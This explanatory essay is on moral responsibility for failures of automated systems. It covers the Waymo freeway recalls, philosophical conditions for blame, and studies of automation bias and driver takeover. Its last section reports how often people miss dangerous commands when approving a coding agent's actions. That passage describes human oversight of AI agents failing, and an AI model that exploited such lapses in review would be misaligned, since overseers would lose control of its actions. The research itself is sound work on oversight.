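Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without an operator on board. Waymo also owns the cars, so it is both maker and deployer. In 2026, the cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the early events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six times in April, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the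 San Francisco Bay Area, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

In June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems, all of which had the defect. The report says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Some cars may therefore have entered a construction zone while avoiding another hazard. It is hard to tell from outside the company whether this was a design error or a learning error. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Every car capable of driverless driving had the new software by 29 June, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix a month later.

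The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It later filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy.

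Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A safeguard that checks only for collisions might not keep a car out of an empty closed lane. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a planned route avoids restricted areas. That check still works only if the car detects the lane closure or its map shows it.

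Since nobody was hurt, any blame is for exposing road workers and others to risk. The passengers were not driving and had no reason to expect the error, so the responsibility lies with people at Waymo, whatever the company's legal duties. Roadworks are common on freeways, so a hazard analysis should have included them before the first incident. By June the company had described the failure in its recall report. After the update it had some reason to think the problem was solved, but each new incident weakened that reason. In May it had restricted freeway driving within a day, but in the autumn its cars were still entering closed lanes after eight incidents, and the DMV imposed the restriction.

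Waymo called the eleven episodes "largely isolated incidents". How seriously the company should have taken them depends on both the number of freeway trips and the potential harm. Eleven might be few compared with the number of trips, but the potential harm is high when a car enters a lane where people are working.

The ban could make passengers less safe if they switch to ordinary taxis, since Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But this figure covers all its driverless miles and does not show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways or near road workers, who gain nothing from the ride. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. If its officials accepted weak evidence and a car then hit a worker, they would share responsibility with Waymo because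 they had approved the cars' return.

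## What an operator must know to be to blame

Operators involved in an accident often had a working control and enough time to use it, but had not realised that anything was wrong. Whether this excuses them depends on what they did not know and why. Like officials who approve a system on weak evidence, they can be at fault for not knowing something they should have found out.

### Four things to know

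Suppose a supervisor watches 20 delivery robots from an office and has a working stop button. Mud covers one robot's camera, and a small yellow warning appears on the screen. It stays there for four minutes, but the supervisor does not notice it, and the robot knocks over a pedestrian.

The supervisor would clearly be to blame if they had known that the robot was failing, that it could hurt someone, that the stop button would prevent this, and that they ought to press it. But a supervisor can lack any part of this knowledge. A new recruit might read the warning but believe that the robot steers by laser and doesn't need its camera. Someone else might see the danger but think that the button only cancels future deliveries, or that the engineers deal with camera faults.

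According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, a person knows enough to be to blame if they are aware of a significant risk of harm to others and of at least one permissible alternative. So an operator does not need to foresee the specific injury, such as a broken wrist.

A true belief can be enough for blame, even if the evidence for it is too poor to make it knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Gideon Rosen's case of Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he had poor evidence for his true belief that it was poison, but he is no less to blame. Likewise, an operator who correctly believes a rumour that the machine is faulty, and lets it run, can't use the rumour's unreliability as an excuse.

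Operators may be to blame even if they are unsure whether there is a danger. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who know that they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status are to blame if they kill it without a compelling reason. By similar reasoning, a supervisor who can't tell whether the warning is genuine but lets the robot carry on risks harming the pedestrian and has little excuse.

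Philosophers disagree most about whether blame requires knowing that one ought to act. Rosen holds that ignorance of morality can excuse, just as ignorance of fact can. Others, including Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert, hold that people who knowingly injure someone show contempt for that person's interests, whether or not they think it wrong. On their view, a supervisor who sincerely believes that punctual deliveries matter more than injured pedestrians has no excuse, but one who wrongly thinks the engineers are handling the fault might be excused, because that is a mistake of fact.

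### Tracing blame to a knowing fault

The supervisor who missed the warning did not know that the robot was failing, and so had no reason to think about the rest. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that such a person is to blame only if the ignorance goes back to something they knew was wrong when they did it. The argument has four steps:

- A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
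- People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so they can be to blame for ignorance only through an earlier act or omission that led to it. Holly Smith called this a "benighting act".
- A person is to blame for a benighting act only if they knew that it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing.
- The chain must therefore end in something the person did while consciously believing that it was wrong.

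Suppose the supervisor missed the warning because they were reading the news on their phone. If they thought "I shouldn't be doing this" and kept reading, they are to blame. If the thought never occurred to them, an investigator has to look for an earlier choice they knew was wrong, perhaps skipping a training session on distraction. But they may have believed the session was optional, in which case the investigator has to look further back.

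Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that if we trace a person's ignorance back to its source, we rarely find a point where they knowingly did wrong, so most people who do wrong in ignorance are not to blame. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever tell whether someone is to blame. A supervisor who picks up their phone against their own judgement looks just like one who has persuaded themselves that a quick glance is harmless.

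The requirement of a conscious thought is hard to defend. An experienced supervisor knows that they should watch the screen without thinking so every minute. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could escape blame by never thinking about what they were doing. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller prefer an idea from Levy's later work, that a person is aware of information if they can recall it effortlessly and it is guiding what they do. An absent-minded driver who gets home safely was aware of the other cars in this sense. Without an idea like this, they argue, we could not hold distracted drivers responsible for injuring people.

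Philip Robichaud weakens the requirement further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses his example of a driver who thinks checking the brake lights would be good but not required. The lights fail and someone dies. Robichaud holds that the driver can be to blame, because they had enough reason to check. Levy replies that when people have good but indecisive reasons on both sides, trivial factors determine what they do, so nobody can reasonably expect them to choose well. This reply is weaker for operators, because an employer can make checking a rule.

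### Blame for failing to notice

All these views excuse a supervisor who was facing the screen, had done nothing wrong earlier and missed the warning. George Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller hold that even this person can be to blame. In Sher's best-known example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. A row over her children's misbehaviour keeps her there for hours, and she forgets the dog. When she returns, it is unconscious. She meant no harm, and leaving the dog for a few minutes was not wrong, but she still seems blameworthy.

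On this account, a person is to blame for an unnoticed fault only if they were capable of noticing it, had a fair opportunity to do so, and should have noticed it. The supervisor is to blame because they normally spot such warnings, had four minutes with no other alarms, and had the job of watching. If 30 other warnings had been flashing, the supervisor would not have had a fair opportunity.

Critics object that noticing happens to people and is not something they do, so a lapse is outside their control. Sher accepts this and gives up the control condition. For him it is enough that the lapse came from the person's own make-up, such as Alessandra's concern for her children. This reply is not convincing for operators. A supervisor who scans the screen from left to right may miss a warning in the far corner, but the habit is no evidence of how much they care about pedestrians. Rudy-Hiller replies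 that people have some control over what they notice and remember. A supervisor can keep scanning, or ask for a break when tired. But these are deliberate acts, so Rosen could say that any blame is for knowingly failing to do them.

It is also hard to establish that someone could have noticed. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at how the person did in similar situations, which is easier to check in a control room with logs than in a school car park. If the supervisor caught 98 of the last 100 similar warnings, they were capable of catching this one. If they caught 40, they may have lacked the ability, or they may not have cared enough to use it. Their colleagues' results at the same screen would help to show which, and if everyone catches about 40, the problem is probably the screen.

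But a supervisor who catches 98% of warnings still misses 2 in 100, so a company whose robots produce 10,000 warnings a year should expect about 200 misses. Its managers can work this out before anyone gets hurt. If they rely on the screen alone, it may be easier to trace a knowing fault to them than to the supervisor.

### Beckers's condition, with numbers

A formal definition of responsibility has to take a side in this dispute. Besides requiring that the action was a CNESS cause of the outcome, Beckers sets a condition on what the agent believed beforehand. Let Pr stand for the agent's own probabilities. An agent who did *a* meets the condition if there was an alternative *b* for which one of these holds:

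- Pr(outcome if *a*) > Pr(outcome if *b*).
- The two probabilities are equal, but the agent thought that *a* was more likely than *b* to be a cause of the outcome.

Suppose a doctor at the digital tumour board believes that following the system has a 0.02 chance of harming the patient and overriding it has a 0.05 chance. If the doctor follows the system and this causes harm, they are not responsible, because no alternative seemed safer. Now suppose that, before the doctor decides, an alarm leads them to raise their estimate for following the system to 0.10, while their estimate for overriding it stays at 0.05. If they still follow the system and this causes harm, they are responsible, because overriding it seemed safer.

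Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It compares the chosen action with the safest one (if several are equally safe, with the one least likely to be a cause):

degree = [Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *b*)] + α × [Pr(*a* causes it) − Pr(*b* causes it)].

The last bracket counts as zero if it is negative, and α sets its weight. After the alarm, the first bracket is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the degree is at least 0.05. If the doctor thinks either choice would be a cause of any harm that followed it, the last bracket is also 0.05. With α = 0.5, the degree is 0.075.

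The rule for equal probabilities deals with cases like a firing squad in which each member is certain that the others will shoot. No single shot changes the chance of death, but each member could have avoided being a cause of it. The same applies when an oncologist and a radiologist must both press an override and the oncologist is sure that the radiologist won't. The chance of harm is 0.10 whatever the oncologist does, but doing nothing would make the oncologist's inaction a cause of any harm, and pressing would not. An oncologist who does nothing is therefore responsible to degree α × 0.10. If the model includes a variable for the wire, the same calculation applies to a doctor who doesn't press a button that they know is disconnected, though responsibility is much harder to accept in that case.

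For Beckers, someone can be responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy knows that it makes nausea more likely and is responsible for the nausea, but whether the doctor is to blame also depends on what the treatment prevented and what downsides the alternatives had.

The definition gives the wrong answer about an operator who never looks. If the alarm appeared on a second screen that the doctor never opened, the doctor would still believe that the risks are 0.02 and 0.05, and so would not be to blame under the definition. Beckers informally states the condition as that the agent "should have been able to foresee" the result, but the formal version uses only what the agent actually believed.

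One repair is to replace the doctor's probabilities with those of a reasonable person who had checked everything the doctor could and should have checked. That person would have seen the alarm and put the risks at 0.10 and 0.05, so the degree is again at least 0.05. This is close to Sher's and Rudy-Hiller's view of ignorance.

Another repair, closer to Rosen and Zimmerman, keeps the doctor's actual beliefs but applies the definition to the earlier choice not to open the screen. Suppose the doctor expects an alarm in one case in ten. The 0.02 is then an average of 0.10 in the cases with an alarm and about 0.011 in the others. A doctor who looked, and overrode the system whenever there was an alarm, would face an overall risk of

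0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.015.

If looking would have saved the patient, the doctor is responsible to a degree of at least 0.005, because not looking raises the risk from 0.015 to 0.02. This is a tenth of the other figure, 0.05, because the alarm was only a possibility when the doctor decided not to look. But a doctor who keeps the screen closed for 200 patients should expect to harm one more of them than a doctor who looks.

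This repair doesn't work if the doctor has never heard of the second screen, because we then have to ask why not, which restarts Rosen's search for an earlier fault. The reasonable-person version avoids that search, but someone has to decide what the doctor should have looked at.

### How a monitor creates a duty to look

The information a doctor should check depends partly on what the hospital has installed. Suppose the network sometimes scores patients unlike any in its training data, and nobody at the bedside can tell when this happens. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation for such a patient has a good excuse. If the hospital then adds a display that flags these patients, a doctor who ignores it loses that excuse, even though they are behaving exactly as before.

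The display creates two demands. A duty of inquiry requires people to seek information, such as by opening the display before each approval. A norm of awareness requires them to notice what matters once it is in front of them. A hospital can write the duty of inquiry into its protocol and check the logs, but it can't make a doctor notice something by ordering them to. A doctor who opens the display every time but once overlooks the flag has met the duty of inquiry. Rosen would excuse this doctor, but Rudy-Hiller might not.

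The duty to look has limits. In the example with the second screen, looking lowers the chance of harm by 0.005, so it is worthwhile if the harm is more than 200 times as bad as the burden of looking. A needless operation is far more than 200 times as bad as ten seconds at a screen. But if the hospital adds 15 such screens, a doctor may not have time for them all, and should know which ones to check. *Don't blame me* (2026) recommends telling overseers clearly where their responsibilities end, partly so that they do not become scapegoats.

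Babushkina, a philosopher of technology, argues that because AI takes over part of a person's thinking, people who decide with its help have a broader duty to evaluate their reasons for believing its output. In her example, you will adopt an animal if it is a dog, and your only evidence is the output of a classifier with a "high success rate". Every wolf in its training pictures was standing in snow, so the classifier identifies wolves by the snow. Its success rate holds only for similar pictures, and it may mistake a wolf on grass for a dog.

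Babushkina argues that users are free to seek information, so they may be to blame for letting their own knowledge erode unless someone deceived or forced them. This is reasonable for a doctor who could ask which patients the makers tested the system on, but too harsh on someone who has no way of finding out about the snow. A seller who advertises the success rate without mentioning its limits also comes close to deceiving the buyer.

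A monitor can give an operator an excuse as well as take one away. The clinical alarm described earlier catches 95% of failures, so when it stays silent, the chance of a failure falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. A doctor who knows this and relies on the silence is acting reasonably, even if the alarm has missed a failure.

### Reasons or a record of reliability

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that an operator who can see a system's output, but not how the system arrived at it, often needs an explanation of that particular output to know enough to be responsible for following it.

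Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects a Black applicant called April because a system recommended it. The system is biased, but a trustworthy body has accredited it, so Herbert reasonably believes that it is fair. He knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. They conclude that he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. An explanation of the recommendation might have shown him that the system gave weight to her university, hobbies and postcode. He could then have noticed that these indicated her race, and compared her with similar candidates.

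In another version, Herbert has already put April in his top three, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't weigh the system's reasons against his own, so Baum and colleagues consider his choice arbitrary whichever list he follows. The dilemma, as they present it, is that the recommendation adds nothing when the system and the human agree, and undermines the responsibility the human was meant to bear when they disagree.

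Both halves of the dilemma have weaknesses. Agreement is useful if the two judgements are independent, because it makes a mistake less likely. When they disagree, Herbert's choice need not be arbitrary. If the system was right in 80% of their past disagreements, he has a good reason to follow it. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help, but point out that the human's and the system's records may be equally good. It can also be hard to tell who was right, especially in hiring, where nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

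Others think that evidence of reliability is enough. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend "computational reliabilism", the view that good evidence of an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result, even if nobody can follow how it works. Medicine already relies on such evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

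Beckers's condition fits this view. The doctor who compared 0.02 with 0.05 needed to know how often each choice leads to harm, not how the network works. But in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that justifying a belief is different from ethically justifying an action. A doctor who has good grounds to believe that surgery offers the best odds of survival can still wrong the patient by not asking whether they want it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma consider the further worry that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

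Opponents of mandatory explanations also warn that preferring a less accurate system because it is easier to understand could lead to deaths, and some have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them, and a more accurate system won't save lives if clinicians refuse to use it.

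What an operator must know depends on what would make the decision wrong. Rejecting April because of her race is wrong even if the company ends up with a good manager, so Herbert needs to know why the system ranked her low, which accuracy figures don't show. Surgery that harms a patient is bad because of its result, so a doctor can often rely on the success rate, provided it is the rate for patients like this one. An average over thousands of patients does not reveal the risk to someone with a rare genetic predisposition, just as Babushkina's classifier gives no warning about wolves on grass.

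Explanations can also mislead. Many tools explain an opaque system by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues object that the decision still rests on the opaque model, as HealthExec reports in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system, make fewer mistakes with it and justify their decisions.

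In assigning blame, however, a false explanation may be worse than none. Suppose a tool tells Herbert that April ranked low because of her short work history, when the real reason was her postcode. He still doesn't know that he is discriminating, and he now has a better excuse. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to give the information that the system actually relied on, even if that information is false. This assumes that a system can have reasons at all. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend that assumption in *The Reasons of AI Systems* on the ground that people use these systems because they work so well.

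Recent work mostly holds that the need for explanation depends on how a system is used. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that carefully designed oversight can keep humans fully responsible even if they do not know all the technical details, but that people have to build the capacity for this oversight into the system. *Don't blame me* argues that the overseer's understanding should come first when oversight is meant to prevent unethical outcomes, but may matter less when it is meant to improve performance. By that standard, Herbert needs more insight into his system than a factory inspector who uses AI to catch a few more defects.

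### Whether knowledge is part of control

Baum and colleagues treat Herbert's problem as a lack of knowledge, but they note that it could also be a lack of control. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, control is the ability to respond to reasons, and Herbert can't respond to reasons that the system doesn't show him. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller make the general claim that the epistemic condition is an aspect of control, because responding to reasons already includes being able to notice the facts that matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a few philosophers go further and deny that there is a distinct epistemic condition.

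Whether knowledge is part of control or a separate condition rarely changes who is to blame. A supervisor with a working stop button and a blank screen has an excuse on either view, unless the blank screen is their own fault. But the choice affects what a company can claim. If knowledge is separate, the company can truthfully say that its supervisor had control of the robots and only lacked information. If knowledge is part of control, that claim is false, because the supervisor needed information as well as the button to have control.

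It is more useful for investigators to treat control and knowledge separately, because a dead button and a blank screen have different causes, and different people are usually responsible for them. But as the case of the supervisor with two cars showed, investigators still have to ask about both in relation to the same danger.

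## Whether operators can use their controls in practice

Whether a supervisor should have noticed a warning depends partly on how well other people perform at the same screen. Researchers have measured this by giving doctors wrong advice, asking drivers to take back the wheel and mixing dangerous commands in with routine ones. The control usually works in these experiments, but people fail because they do not realise that they need it, or realise too late.

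### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was misleading in half of the readings. The residents chose between a biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up scan and routine screening. Those in their first three years of training chose correctly in 77% of cases with a sound estimate but 45% with a misleading one. When the patient had cancer, a misleading estimate cut their accuracy from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were about 90% accurate with either kind of estimate.

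The beginners did have doubts about the misleading estimates. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence was 3 in those estimates and 4 in the sound ones, while the advanced residents gave the misleading ones a 1. The beginners probably did not know enough about breast imaging to change their decisions because of a vague doubt.

Experience gave less protection against wrong AI suggestions in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what was supposedly a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists classified fewer than half of those 12 mammograms correctly. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller drop in accuracy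 among clinicians diagnosing autism, whose confidence did not follow their accuracy.

| Study | Participants | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
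| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* | Experienced and inexperienced clinicians | 62.5% | 40.0% |

Doctors may repeat a machine's mistake because of automation bias, the obvious explanation, or because a hard case can mislead them both. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues controlled for case difficulty by showing each case with a sound estimate to some residents and with a misleading one to others. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors make the machine's mistake without seeing its suggestion. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some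 with an AI assistant on screen and some without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Much of the agreement therefore came from mistakes that doctors also made without the assistant, and the remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance.

The assistant still helped overall. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the study's authors is affiliated with the assistant's maker. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar balance among people reading X-rays. AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was correct and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 for students). If those effects stayed constant, the AI would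 have to be wrong in almost three-quarters of cases before it made readers less accurate on average. It can therefore be sensible for doctors to pay attention to the advice, even though it leads to some mistakes they would have avoided alone.

A system can also mislead operators when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases with AI errors.

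General training about AI does not remove the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of ChatGPT's answers, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

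In all these studies, the doctors had the causal power to reject the advice but didn't know that it was wrong. This is to be expected of beginners, who went wrong more often than not in the breast-imaging experiment. A hospital that leaves a beginner alone with the system is more at fault than the beginner. An advanced resident who makes the same mistake has less of an excuse, because colleagues at that stage avoid it about nine times in ten. But the older experiment shows that this standard doesn't apply to every task.

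### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Giving doctors more knowledge by explaining an AI system's advice does not reliably improve their performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations worsened it. In three studies, an explanation made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

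When a system mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, its explanation may only highlight the shadow. A doctor who knows what such shadows look like can spot the mistake, but a beginner may see the highlighting as further evidence of a tumour. Because the explanation comes from the system that made the error, it also gives the doctor no independent reason to doubt the diagnosis.

There is less evidence on displays of a system's certainty. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that these displays improved diagnosis overall, but that clinicians did worse when the display showed high certainty.

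*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more promising result from a randomised trial with 72 doctors. The doctors assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

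The light probably helped because it brought in judgements from outside ChatGPT, though the trial did not test it separately from the benchmark score. It would help much less with errors that all the models share. The advice in the trial was also wrong half the time, which gave the light far more chances to help than it would have on a ward.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested ways of withholding the machine's advice until people had formed their own view on whether two photographs showed the same person. Delaying the advice, or giving it only on request, did not significantly improve their overall performance. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether or not it was correct, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who did not ask avoided some of the machine's errors but also missed some of its correct answers.

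### Skill and attention that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people to deal with failures but takes away the practice they need to do so. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured the resulting loss of skill among doctors using AI. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists began using a system that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the system, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

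That is a large drop for experienced doctors, but the study had no control group, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of it. Investigators usually judge a lapse by asking whether the doctor would normally have seen the growth. If the effect is real, they have to decide whether "normally" means before or after the hospital installed the system. Doctors are unlikely to notice such a decline from one patient to the next, but the hospital can measure it.

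Attention fades much faster than skill. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the rare occasions when it made a double step. They missed more of these after half an hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It affects even people who are trying to do well, so it threatens the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. The problem is worse when a system is reliable, because the person watching has even less to find.

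### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers of partly automated cars face both problems at once and have little time to respond. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over or to a hazard, but averages ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds across experimental conditions. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

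Most of those experiments put drivers under time pressure. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead let 26 people in a simulator, travelling at about 113 km/h, take over when they felt ready. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds.

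Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after automation switched off before they could keep the car steady in its lane.

Whether these times are short enough depends on how much warning drivers get. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping covers cars that let the driver look away. After such a car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. This gives the median reader in Eriksson and Stanton's study about 4 seconds to spare, but the slowest drivers need longer and depend on the automatic stop. Cars that require constant supervision may give much less time. If a lane-centring system switches off 5 seconds after it alerts an inattentive driver, the median reader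 will take over about a second too late, and at 113 km/h the car will travel about 30 metres in that second with nobody steering.

Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to prevent a crash. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. Of the drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Their brakes and steering worked, but they expected the car to avoid it.

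Drivers therefore fail in two ways. When the warning gives them less time than a person needs, they lack the causal power to change the result, however willing they are. Drivers who have time but trust the car to act lack knowledge instead. If more than a quarter of attentive drivers make this mistake after half an hour, the maker should expect it.

A driver who picks up a phone in a car they must supervise is more clearly at fault, because they chose to look away. If drivers are allowed to read in the car, one who takes 6 seconds to respond is not at fault.

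### People who approve a software agent's actions

Software agents request permission far more often than cars request help. A coding agent may request approval each time it wants to run a command, delete a file or contact another computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

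If 97% of commands were harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To find out whether people catch harmful commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% for people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

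Someone who refused 3% of requests at random would also refuse 3% of the dangerous ones. After 50 requests, the testers were doing little better than that, although the 97% approval rate comes from a different group of people.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on someone else's project in a test environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

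Many users stop reviewing altogether. About a quarter of interactive sessions in Anthropic's data started in a mode that skips permission checks. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, in The Decoder, cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. Experienced users may still be supervising in another way. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, in Digital Watch, reports that they interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, so they have partly replaced approving actions in advance with stopping the agent when necessary.

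The requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

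Close review does not guarantee that operators will catch errors either. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that those tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

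The researchers traced where each of the 43 attempts went wrong:

- In 29, the programmer relied on the built-in tests or made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work.
- In 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

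In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again might not have exposed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. To think of that test, the programmer needed some idea of what could go wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

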